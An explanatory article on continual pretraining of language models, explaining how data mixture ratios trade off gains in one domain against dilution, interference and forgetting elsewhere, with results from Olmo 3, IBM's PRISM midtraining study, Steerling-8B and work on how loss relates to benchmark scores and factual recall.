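# Cross-domain trade-offs in the continual pretraining of language models, and how to balance the data mixture

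## What is continual pretraining, and why does it need a mixture ratio?

Continual pretraining is the further training of an already trained language model on more text, usually to improve it in a chosen domain, such as mathematics, computer code, law, finance, or a language it handles poorly. A domain is a group of texts of one kind or from one source. Continual pretraining costs far less than training a model from scratch, but a model trained further mostly on mathematics may get better at mathematics and worse at general knowledge or code. How much worse depends largely on what other text the developers include and on the mixture, which is the proportion of each kind of text.

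### What a model learns from predicting text

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers have the model predict each token in an enormous body of text from the ones before it, and adjust the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody has to label the text by hand.

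*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the standard textbook, gives examples of what a model can learn by predicting the next word. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires a little arithmetic, and predicting who wrote *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about literature. A model that repeatedly sees professors called "he" will learn that pattern too. What a model learns in pretraining therefore depends on which texts the developers chose and how much of each they included.

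Pretraining reduces a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in twelve gives about 2.5. The average loss over many tokens measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the average rises by 0.10, the typical probability of the right token has dropped by about a tenth of its previous value, whatever that value was.

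Loss on a domain is the same average, taken over text from that domain that the developers held out of training. A model therefore has a separate loss for each domain, such as web pages, code or financial news. Because some kinds of text are more predictable than others, comparing losses across domains is less useful than comparing the loss on one domain before and after further training. Large laboratories track these losses. For example, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of log-perplexity, essentially this loss, on held-out code for the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward.

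*Parameter Golf* (2026) defines bits-per-byte as the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text. This puts models that split text into different tokens on the same scale.

### Why developers continue a finished model

The plainest reason for continual pretraining is cost. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports training times for a model with 32 billion parameters. The first pretraining, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took about 44 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors. A later stage on 100 billion selected tokens, which the team ran twice in parallel, took about a day and a half, including evaluations. A developer who wants a better model for code would much rather pay for the later stage than for another full pretraining.

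New text also keeps appearing as facts and usage change, and privacy rules keep sensitive or proprietary documents out of the first training corpus (Chen, Sun and colleagues, *Beyond Static Models*, 2026). *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists new languages and later time periods as targets alongside new domains.

Companies now continue the pretraining of models that others built. Lorica's *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026) describes how Thomson Reuters first tried light adjustments to commercial models, which improved on the targeted tasks but got worse on others. The company now takes a strong open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, and continues pretraining it on Thomson Reuters data. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did something similar on a larger scale. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes starting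 from Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, and continuing its pretraining on a mix dominated by code. These developers inherit a great deal of general competence, which further pretraining can erode.

### Continual pretraining, midtraining and instruction tuning

Continual pretraining uses the same procedure as the original pretraining. The model still predicts the next token of raw text, with the same loss. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as continuing to train as if the new data came at the end of the original pretraining data.

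Instruction tuning comes later and trains the model on questions, commands and requests, each paired with a good response. It turns a model that predicts text into an assistant that answers. The loss is still token prediction, so instruction tuning differs from continual pretraining in its data and purpose, and it usually uses much less text.

Midtraining is harder to define, but the term most often means a short stage of continual pretraining on selected data, between pretraining and instruction tuning. This stage is now standard in open models such as Olmo 3. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of midtraining as improving chosen skills while keeping the basic ones.

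Writers disagree about how continual pretraining differs from midtraining. *Notes on Midtraining* (Wolfe, 2026) distinguishes them mostly by origin, since continued pretraining tends to start from a finished model, often another organisation's, while midtraining is a stage that the original developers planned. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) distinguishes them by data. It defines midtraining as keeping some general text in the run, and continued pretraining as the limiting case with none. The question of mixture ratios is best served by a broad definition, in which continual pretraining covers any further training on raw text and midtraining is its short, planned form, because the ratio is calculated the same way whoever built the starting model.

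### The mixture and what it weighs

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Zanette, 2026) shows that all these stages, and reinforcement learning as well, can run under one likelihood-based training objective. On that view, the developer only has to decide which data to use, in what proportions, and when.

A mixture of *m* domains is a list of non-negative shares, *p* = (*p*₁, …, *p*ₘ), that add up to 1. With a token budget of *T* tokens for the whole run, domain *i* supplies *p*ᵢ × *T* tokens (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026, *Olmix*). A domain can be as broad as everything from one source or as narrow as one topic within it.

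Training on such a mixture amounts to minimising the share-weighted sum of the domain losses, which Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, write out in this form:

$$L(\theta, p) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \, L_i(\theta), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i = 1$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and *L*ᵢ for the average loss on domain *i*. Suppose the losses are 2.50 on web pages, 1.20 on code and 1.50 on mathematics, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The weighted sum is 1.25 + 0.36 + 0.30 = 1.91. Cutting the web loss by 0.10 lowers the sum by 0.05, while the same cut in the mathematics loss lowers it by only 0.02. The shares therefore determine how large an increase in one domain's loss can be offset by an improvement in another. A domain with a share of zero drops out of the sum, so its loss can rise without limit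 and leave the training objective unchanged.

Developers cannot choose the shares by minimising the formula over *p* as well as θ, because that would mean training on code alone, which has the lowest of the three losses (1.20). They have to judge a mixture by how well the finished model does on held-out text in every domain they care about. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write this as two nested problems. The inner one trains the model on a given mixture, and the outer one searches for the mixture whose trained model has the lowest held-out loss. Taken literally, this requires a full training run for each candidate mixture.

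Many continued runs have just two kinds of text: domain data, from the field the run is meant to improve, and general data, which resembles what the model first trained on. One number, the mixture ratio, then describes the mixture. *CMR Scaling Law* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the domain tokens divided by all tokens, *R* = domain / (domain + general). Keeping general data in the run is called replay. With a budget of 100 billion tokens and a ratio of 30%, the model trains on 30 billion tokens of, say, mathematics and 70 billion of replay. At a ratio of 100%, there is no replay.

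### Ten points more for mathematics

The shares must add up to 1, so with a fixed token budget, more data from one domain means less from others. In a 100-billion-token run, raising the share of mathematics by ten percentage points leaves 10 billion fewer tokens for other text, though the developers can choose which text to cut.

The midtraining mixture of Olmo 3 is a convenient real example because its budget was almost exactly 100 billion tokens, so each per cent of the mixture is about 1 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues list 24 sources. The table groups them by kind and shows two ways of finding the ten points.

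| Kind of text | Olmo 3 midtraining mixture | +10 for mathematics, all from web pages | +10 for mathematics, every other kind cut in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Code | 20.0 | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| Questions and answers | 13.9 | 13.9 | 12.2 |
| Worked reasoning | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Instructions | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Web pages | 27.4 | 17.4 | 24.0 |

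If the extra ten billion tokens of mathematical text replace only web pages, web pages lose more than a third of their tokens. If they replace all the other kinds of text in proportion, each kind loses about an eighth. The pool of mathematical text for this mixture held about 21 billion tokens, and the mixture already used 19 billion of them, so most of the extra ten billion would have to be repeats or newly written material.

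### Dilution, forgetting, interference and positive transfer

An invented example shows what can happen to a domain that gets fewer tokens. A model has a loss of 2.50 on web pages, and its developers continue pretraining it in four runs, each starting from that same model.

| Run | Web tokens | Mathematics tokens | Web loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | none | 2.45 |
| B | 50 billion | 50 billion | 2.50 |
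| C | 50 billion | none | 2.47 |
| D | 2 billion | 98 billion | 2.60 |

Run D is the clearest case of harm. Its web loss ends 0.10 higher than it started, so the typical probability of the right token falls from about 8.2% to 7.4%. This is forgetting, which means a rise in loss, or a fall in skill, on an earlier domain relative to the model before the continued run. Liu and colleagues measure it as the increase in loss on text from the original pretraining distribution. Continual learning researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

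Run B shows no forgetting, since its web loss ends exactly where it began. But the developers still gave up some improvement on web text, because run A reached a loss of 2.45 with the same token budget. Part of that 0.05 gap is dilution, which is a domain improving less because its share of a fixed token budget has shrunk. Run C has the same 50 billion web tokens as run B and no mathematics, and it reaches 2.47, so halving the web text accounts for 0.02 of the gap.

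The other 0.03 is the difference between run C and run B, which trained on equal amounts of web text. Only the mathematics can account for it. This is interference, when training on one domain makes another worse even with the other's token count held constant. In symbols, the gap splits as

$$L_B - L_A = (L_C - L_A) + (L_B - L_C)$$

with dilution in the first bracket and interference in the second. Dilution alone could never have produced run D. Taking web tokens away removes an improvement, and at worst leaves the loss at 2.50.

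The second bracket can also be negative. If run B had ended at 2.45, the mathematics data would have lowered the web loss by 0.02 compared with run C, enough to make up for all the missing web text. This is positive transfer, where training on one domain lowers the loss on another.

It matters whether a developer is seeing dilution or interference, because a larger budget fixes dilution but may not reduce interference if the extra tokens include more mathematics. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) uses two designs to compare models trained from scratch on ordinary language and code. In its "competitive" design, the total stays at 132 billion tokens, so language text shrinks as the share of code grows, and any harm mixes dilution with interference, as in runs A and B. In its "additive" design, the language text stays at 132 billion tokens and the code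 is added on top, as in runs C and B. The total is then the language tokens divided by (1 − *m*), where *m* is the share of code, so a run with 50% code is twice as long. The additive design is a better but imperfect test for interference, since a longer run also gives the model more training steps. It is arguably closer to how developers build a new model, when they can add code without removing language text, but a continued run with a fixed token budget allows only the competitive design.

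## How much do other domains lose when training favours one?

When continued pretraining favours one domain, scores in the others usually end a few points lower than they would under a balanced mixture. In the main published experiments, the gap is mostly 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale, as long as the run keeps a good deal of general text. Leaving a domain out altogether can lower scores in it by 20 or 30 points, and a model that continues only on short texts can lose nearly all its ability to find facts in long ones. Some mixtures, though, have caused no measurable loss.

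These figures are benchmark scores, not losses. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right, so higher is better. Nearly all the experiments fix the token budget, so a lower score can reflect dilution, interference or both.

### Two lopsided mixtures for Olmo 3

While developing the midtraining stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained models on two skewed data mixtures to compare with the one they eventually used. Each run was 100 billion tokens long. The question-answering mix had larger shares of web pages, questions and answers, and instructions, and contained no mathematics, code or worked reasoning. The math-code-thinking mix had larger shares of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and contained no questions and answers or instructions. It kept web pages so that the text would not differ too much from the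 pretraining data.

Each score below is an average over a group of benchmarks. "Free-form answers" covers tests in which the model mostly writes its answer instead of choosing one from a list. "Gaps in code" means supplying the missing middle of a program.

| Mix | Mathematics | Code | Gaps in code | Multiple choice, science | Multiple choice, other | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
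| Final | 57.3 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 |
| Math-code-thinking | 60.8 | 35.6 | 37.7 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Question-answering | 27.5 | 11.9 | 0.1 | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 |

The math-code-thinking mix scored 3.5 points higher than the final mix in mathematics and 4.4 higher in code, but 3.9 lower on science questions, 7.8 lower on other multiple-choice questions and 7.2 lower on free-form answers. It is a poor choice for a developer who cares about anything besides mathematics and code.

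The question-answering mix did worse. Mathematics, code and worked reasoning make up nearly half of the final mix, so dropping them freed many tokens for other text. Even so, no question-answering group gained more than 0.7 points, and scores on free-form answers fell by 0.6. Mathematics ended 29.8 points below the final mix and code 19.3 below. Question answering seems to have already had about as much data as it could use in the final mix, which is why the two skewed mixtures have such different trade-offs.

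The comparison doesn't include scores from before midtraining, which are needed to tell how much of this is forgetting. A separate table gives them for the finished 7-billion-parameter model at the end of pretraining: 64.0 on science questions, 71.9 on other multiple choice, 68.5 on free-form answers, 23.5 in mathematics and 19.8 in code. Relative to those scores, the math-code-thinking mix lost between 1.5 and 2.6 points on each of the three question-answering groups. So only about 2.3 points of the 7.8-point gap on non-science multiple choice look like forgetting, and the rest is improvement that the model missed. The question-answering mix lost about 8 points in code but gained 4 in mathematics, even though it contained no mathematical sources.

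These differences are rough. The team tested its mixtures on earlier checkpoints while pretraining was still running, and the final mix scored 76.1 on non-science multiple choice in one comparison and 77.4 in another. If the skewed runs started from a weaker checkpoint, the real forgetting was smaller. The score of 0.1 on filling gaps in code probably isn't forgetting either, because the task is introduced in the midtraining code and a model that never saw that code wouldn't have learned it. The team rearranged half the documents in that code so that the model has to predict a missing middle section.

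LLM360's K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Ettinger and colleagues also tested, showed a similar pattern. In the first stage after pretraining it gained 14 points in mathematics and lost 7.7 on free-form answers, though later stages recovered most of that loss. There was no control run, so the cause is uncertain. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) made a controlled comparison of full pretraining runs, removing either code or mathematics from a 10-trillion-token corpus and scaling up the remaining domains to fill the gap. Including code was associated with lower scores on knowledge-heavy tasks, and including mathematics with smaller gains in general reasoning. A model trained from scratch has nothing to forget, so dilution and interference alone can cause such trade-offs.

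### Single sources, and data that raised every score

The skewed mixtures changed several sources at once. Ettinger and colleagues also tested sources one at a time, in short runs that mixed the new source with web pages, and compared each run with an equally long one on web pages alone. One source was a set of multiple-choice flashcards that a language model had written from Reddit threads. Another was worked reasoning, text that goes through a problem step by step.

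| Benchmark | Web only, 10 billion tokens | With flashcards | Web only, 5 billion tokens | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.6 | 58.8 | 55.2 | 53.7 |
| School science (ARC) | 78.1 | 80.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| Free-form answers | 53.4 | 52.5 | 53.7 | 52.9 |
| Basic skills | 80.4 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 22.4 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 26.8 |
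| Harder mathematics (Minerva) | 6.1 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 13.6 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 16.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 19.5 |

The flashcards improved multiple-choice scores but lowered mathematics scores by 1.2 to 1.6 points. The reasoning data more than doubled two of the mathematics and code scores, but lowered general knowledge scores by 1.5 points and free-form answer scores by 0.8. None of these small losses means much alone. The two runs trained only on web pages scored 16.0 and 7.9 on HumanEval, so the 1.5-point fall on that test with flashcards could easily be chance. Still, the results match the pattern in the larger runs, where each source helped most on the tests that resemble it and slightly lowered scores elsewhere.

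Some additions caused no loss in other domains. In another pair of 100-billion-token runs, Ettinger and colleagues trained on one intermediate mixture with and without its instruction data and worked reasoning, keeping the total number of tokens the same.

| Mix | Average | Multiple choice, science | Multiple choice, other | Free-form answers | Mathematics | Code | Gaps in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
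| Without instructions and reasoning | 48.8 | 63.6 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 43.1 | 23.3 | 29.2 |
| With them | 50.7 | 64.9 | 75.7 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 24.4 | 31.9 |

Every score rose even though the added text took tokens away from everything else, so a fixed token budget doesn't always force a loss in some domain. These two kinds of data span subjects, and they may improve the model more per token than the text they replaced.

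Part of the rise from 48.8 to 50.7 may come from leaked benchmark questions. The team made this mixture before it searched its midtraining data for copies of those questions, and the search found many in Flan, one of the two instruction sources. On some tests, including two reading tests in the free-form group, a run on the uncleaned data scored substantially higher than a matched run on the cleaned data.

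### How a flat average hid five-point drops

The largest published comparison across different models comes from IBM. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) midtrained seven open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on about 27 billion tokens each. For one of them, Granite-3.3 8B, they compared three mixtures: one with mathematics, one with mathematics and code, and one with mathematics, code and science. All three also contained general web pages and some chat data.

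The mathematics-only mixture raised the model's average over three competition-style mathematics benchmarks from 8.95 to 36.43, while its code score rose only from 2.07 to 2.81. To check for losses elsewhere, Runwal and colleagues used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of general tests with an older and a newer version. The average of the older version's six tests rose slightly, from 66.15 to 66.47, but the individual scores suggest that the gain in mathematics did come with losses elsewhere.

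| Test | Before | Mathematics | Mathematics and code | Mathematics, code and science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | 61.95 | 62.54 | 61.01 | 61.69 |
| Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 83.46 | 78.72 | 78.09 | 78.12 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.56 | 64.29 | 62.65 | 62.98 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 52.24 | 46.04 | 47.36 | 46.96 |
| Resolving ambiguous references (WinoGrande) | 80.35 | 75.30 | 74.74 | 74.90 |
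| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 56.33 | 71.95 | 73.46 | 74.22 |
| **Average of all six** | 66.15 | 66.47 | 66.22 | 66.48 |
| **Average without GSM8K** | 68.11 | 65.38 | 64.77 | 64.93 |

Under every mixture, scores on three of the six tests fell by about 5 or 6 points, while GSM8K scores rose by 16 to 18 points, enough to offset those losses in the average. But the average was meant to detect damage outside mathematics, and GSM8K is a mathematics test. Without GSM8K, the average falls by about 3 points instead of rising slightly.

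The newer version of the leaderboard has the same problem. Its average rose from 20.10 to 22.39 with the mathematics mixture, but almost all of that gain came from a mathematics test, which rose 7.55 points, and a harder general-knowledge exam, which rose 6.04. The other four tests each moved by less than a point.

Runwal and colleagues report the HellaSwag regression and describe it as interference with general benchmarks. They also recommend testing widely because gains in one domain can mask losses in another. But they write in their abstract that midtraining raised the specialist scores "while preserving general performance", which is true of the averages but not of every individual test.

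An average over many tests can hide a large loss on one of them. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) finds general abilities largely intact after training on newer text. Average scores over thirteen tests stayed within 0.01 of the starting model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the worst-hit model lost 0.06 on one test, CommonsenseQA, which alone lowers its average by less than 0.005. A single score could fall by 0.12 with the others unchanged, and the average would still stay within 0.01. The drops were also concentrated in the family of models that gained most on the study's test of recent news, which is what a trade-off would produce.

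An average score can even hide the effect of changing the mixture, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) adapted a model to Québec French and varied how much standard French the run replayed. The average over four general French benchmarks stayed near 38.8% whatever the share, about 3 points below the model's score before the adaptation. But replaying more standard French improved reading comprehension and logical inference, and worsened performance on sentiment tasks that depend on colloquial language.

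### Which drops could be noise?

The most striking loss in the mathematics-only run is also the least certain. Granite's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 22.56 to 17.34. The test has only 198 questions, each with four options, so random guessing would score 25% (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, 2026). Both of Granite's scores are below that. A model can do worse than guessing if it often fails to give a readable answer, so the fall may have little to do with how much science the model knew.

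The 5.2-point drop amounts to about ten of the 198 questions. For two models scoring around 20%, chance alone gives the difference a standard error of roughly 4 points, so the drop is only about 1.3 standard errors. Averaging several attempts at each question would reduce that error somewhat.

Another IBM experiment shows the noise more directly. Runwal and colleagues trained a smaller model, Granite-4 Micro, on the same mixture of mathematics and code for four different lengths, and its GPQA-Diamond scores were 19.19, 23.06, 19.19 and 21.38, with no trend. Ettinger and colleagues ran fourteen benchmarks repeatedly on the same finished models and found GPQA the least repeatable. The same caution applies to gains. Adding science data raised Granite-3.3's score by 6.6 points to 29.12, only a little above guessing.

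The evidence for losses on the general tests is much stronger. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so its standard error is around half a point, and a 5-point fall means about 500 fewer correct answers. WinoGrande has just under 1,300 questions and TruthfulQA about 800, so their scores are noisier, but both scores fell by about 5 or 6 points in three separate training runs, which is unlikely to be chance.

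### Seven models

For the full comparison, Runwal and colleagues trained all seven models on the mixture of mathematics, code and science. Every model gained at least 16 points on the mathematics average, but the general averages were more mixed.

| Model | Older general average | Change | Newer general average | Change | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 66.15 → 66.48 | +0.33 | 20.10 → 23.03 | +2.93 | 8.95 → 48.75 |
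| Granite-4 Micro 3B | 66.01 → 62.91 | −3.10 | 21.82 → 20.53 | −1.29 | 26.28 → 42.96 |
| Granite-4-H Micro 3B | 64.49 → 64.21 | −0.28 | 18.99 → 18.75 | −0.24 | 13.32 → 46.64 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 71.35 → 68.84 | −2.51 | 23.84 → 26.08 | +2.24 | 17.96 → 39.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.88 → 59.99 | −0.89 | 14.89 → 19.68 | +4.79 | 0.59 → 41.28 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 62.76 → 65.21 | +2.45 | 14.09 → 21.46 | +7.37 | 2.24 → 36.41 |
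| Mistral-Small 24B | 74.98 → 69.52 | −5.46 | 27.29 → 27.42 | +0.13 | 9.48 → 47.02 |

The average on the older leaderboard fell in five of the seven models. The claim that general performance held up is fair for Granite-3.3, Granite-4-H Micro and LLaMA if one accepts the averages, but not for Mistral-Small, the largest model in the study, whose older average dropped by 5.46 points. Runwal and colleagues cite Mistral-Small as a larger model that made big gains without severe damage, but they cite only its score on the newer leaderboard, which hardly changed.

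The real loss is probably larger than 5.46 points, because the older average includes GSM8K. If Mistral-Small's GSM8K score did not fall, its scores on the other five tests fell by at least 6.5 points on average. The averages may also understate the other models' losses, since the GSM8K score masked losses on other tests for Granite-3.3, the one model with a published breakdown.

The two models that began with the highest older averages, Mistral-Small and Nemotron-H, lost 5.5 and 2.5 points, while LLaMA, which began with one of the lowest, gained. Stronger models may have more to lose, but this is only a guess, since the comparison covers just seven models from different families. The results also don't cover models above 24 billion parameters.

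In the experiment that varied the length of the run for Granite-4 Micro, most of the drop in the older average and most of the gain in mathematics came within the first 10.5 billion tokens. The older average fell from 66.01 to 63.45 over 10.5 billion tokens, and was 63.16 after 31.5 billion. Mathematics rose from 26.28 to 40.21 over the shorter run and to 42.42 over the longer one.

### Long documents

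Midtraining did the most damage to the ability to use long texts, which none of the general averages measures. Runwal and colleagues midtrained on pieces of text of about 8,000 tokens, but Granite-3.3 had already learned to handle much longer ones. They used RULER, a benchmark of artificial tasks such as finding a fact in a long document, to test this ability before and after midtraining on mathematics and code.

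| Length of document | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 85.81 | 89.02 |
| 16,000 tokens | 82.40 | 60.44 |
| 64,000 tokens | 64.91 | 11.71 |
| 128,000 tokens | 59.09 | 6.46 |

The model got slightly better on inputs as long as its training pieces, but lost 22 points at twice that length. At 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, its score fell from 59 to 6, a drop too large to plausibly be noise. A short extra training stage on long documents later recovered a good part of the loss.

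The same model scored slightly higher on both general leaderboards, rising from 66.15 to 66.22 on one and from 20.10 to 22.63 on the other. If its developers had looked only at those averages and the mathematics and code scores, they would have seen improvement everywhere.

Mathematics can also lose when training favours something else. After midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to handle long documents, with two thirds of the tokens still coming from the midtraining mixture. Its average mathematics score fell from 69.7 to 61.4, while its code score stayed at 39.7 and its scores on the three question-answering groups changed by 1.3 points or less. The 7-billion-parameter version lost 5.4 points in mathematics.

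### A mixture that improved everything

The best counterexample is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) compared four mixtures of about 10 billion tokens each, starting from the same pretrained model each time. The math-heavy mixture was half web text and half mathematics, and the code-only mixture was entirely code. The balanced mixture combined web text with mathematics, instructions and reference works, and the code-augmented mixture added a billion tokens of code to a similar blend.

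| Mixture | General knowledge (MMLU) | Word problems (GSM8K) | School science (ARC) | Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | Code (HumanEval) | Code (MBPP) | Ambiguous references (WinoGrande) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 29.8 | 14.0 | 48.4 | 67.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 59.6 |
| Math-heavy | 37.6 | 44.1 | 49.2 | 68.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 61.6 |
| Balanced | 41.6 | 32.8 | 49.7 | 69.3 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 61.6 |
| Code-augmented | 41.6 | 32.8 | 49.8 | 69.3 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 62.8 |
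| Code-only | 30.3 | 8.6 | 43.4 | 63.0 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 58.3 |

Madsen and colleagues chose the code-augmented mixture because it was the only one that beat the starting model on all seven tests. The code-only mixture had the familiar losses outside code, dropping 5.4 points on word problems, 5.0 on school science and 4.3 on everyday scenes.

The one mixture that improved every benchmark gained little in code. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a rise from 4.9% to 5.5% means that the model solved nine, up from eight. The math-heavy and balanced runs fell to 3.7%, a loss of two problems each. Whether one mixture or three improved every benchmark therefore depended on a few programs.

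A change in the training procedure also confounds these results. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring hidden tokens. Towards the end of pretraining, about 80% of tokens were being hidden, and the model's knowledge scores were falling. Madsen and colleagues returned to a more even spread of hiding rates for the continued runs. When they repeated the code-augmented run with heavy hiding, general knowledge fell from 29.8 to 28.0, whereas it had risen to 41.6 with the more even spread. Both runs used the same mixture, so the finding that no benchmark got worse depends on the change in hiding rates.

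So the model was partly recovering from earlier damage, and no run in the table made the same procedural change on general text alone. Steerling-8B had also seen little mathematics or code, just over 100 billion of its 1.2 trillion tokens, and a model that starts weak in most areas has less to lose and is easier to improve. Granite-3.3 started with an MMLU score of 62.56, against Steerling's 29.8, and lost about 5 points on HellaSwag under a mixture that was also meant to be balanced.

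The full-length run is better evidence than the short ones. Madsen and colleagues trained on 150 billion tokens with the code-augmented recipe, nearly half of it general web text. All seven scores rose, most of them by more than in the short runs. HumanEval went from 4.9 to 8.5, MBPP from 0.4 to 11.0, GSM8K from 14.0 to 44.4 and HellaSwag from 67.3 to 70.3. The change in hiding rates applies to this run too, so it is still unclear how much of the improvement came from the mixture. But the run does show that a model can gain 30 points on GSM8K's word problems in continued training without losing ground on the other six tests.

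## Do loss and benchmark scores show the same damage?

Loss and benchmark scores often show the same damage, but not reliably enough for a developer to check only one. Among models trained from scratch, lower loss usually goes with higher benchmark scores. In continual pretraining, the loss on new documents can keep falling while the model recalls fewer of the facts in them and gets worse at everything else. Benchmark scores can also mislead, dropping to zero when the model has only changed how it writes its answers.

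### Why mixture research balances loss

Most methods for choosing a mixture minimise some kind of loss, because accuracy is a poor guide in small experiments. Each answer counts only as right or wrong, so a slightly higher probability for the right answer often leaves the score unchanged. Accuracy also fluctuates during training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of models with a billion parameters on a school science test varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints (saved versions of the model).

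A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio is the spread of scores between different models divided by the variation among one model's last few checkpoints. Replacing accuracy with the loss on the correct answer raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a test of short programs. On 90% of the benchmarks, the switch also made results from small models more useful for decisions about larger ones.

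Mixture research measures loss either on held-out text from each domain or on correct benchmark answers. Chen and colleagues minimise the benchmark loss in *Olmix*, averaged over 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. Developers who use either loss assume that a lower value means more skill. This assumption is less reliable for domain text, because most of the tokens in a medical article are ordinary words. A model can lower its loss by picking up the style of such articles without learning much medicine.

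The best evidence for the assumption comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on varying amounts of fresh, repeated and paraphrased text. Average accuracy on five tests followed a single curve when plotted against loss on held-out text, whatever the model's size or the kind of text it had repeated. But every run started from scratch and used one corpus with fixed proportions, so the result doesn't show what happens when the proportions change.

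Loss is also too loosely related to benchmark scores to rank similar models. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight training set-ups, and the one with the lowest loss came second in accuracy, with 42.9% against 43.3%, though a gap that small could be noise. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that a model with a lower pretraining loss sometimes did worse on reasoning tasks after later fine-tuning. In continual pretraining, *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on twelve subject areas in turn, moving gradually closer to artificial intelligence research. The model's loss did not clearly correlate with its ranking on a benchmark for that field.

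### Loss fell while factual recall did not improve

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tested the assumption after every epoch (a full pass through the training data) on three instruction-tuned models: OLMo 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The new data were the latest revisions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles connected with 100 people and places, half of which were mentioned often in OLMo's pretraining corpus and half less often. OLMo had already been trained on older versions of these articles, so the style was familiar and only some of the facts were new.

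After each of ten epochs, the models answered 1,000 questions about the people and places. The factual recall score is the share of words in the correct answer that appeared in the model's response. The researchers measured skills outside the domain with 1,400 MMLU questions and 100 questions from SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations.

The table shows the runs with LoRA, a common low-compute method that freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. Mousavi and colleagues report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and the table gives the corresponding loss. They give no figure for the starting models.

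| Model | Loss on the articles, epoch 2 → 10 | Factual recall, before → epoch 2 → 10 | Skills outside the domain, before → epoch 2 → 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 2.11 → 2.03 | 41 → 45 → 35 | 64 → 54 → 56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.46 → 2.33 | 30 → 35 → 40 | 50 → 36 → 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.97 → 1.72 | 52 → 52 → 51 | 72 → 54 → 44 |

Loss fell steadily in all three models, but only the smallest had a net gain in knowledge. OLMo's recall rose by 4 points and then dropped to 6 points below its starting value. Llama 8B had the largest fall in loss but showed no measurable gain in knowledge.

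The models learned some facts and forgot others during training. Mousavi and colleagues counted a person or place as known when the model answered at least 60% of its ten questions correctly. In the tenth epoch, OLMo learned four people or places, forgot seven and kept nine. More training didn't help. When they trained Llama 1B for 100 epochs on just the 100 main articles, recall peaked at about 37% in the first few epochs and then settled between 20% and 23%, below the 30% it started with.

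The questions were not too hard. Given the right article with each question, the models outscored their best continually pretrained versions, by 19 to 25 points on the less-mentioned people and places.

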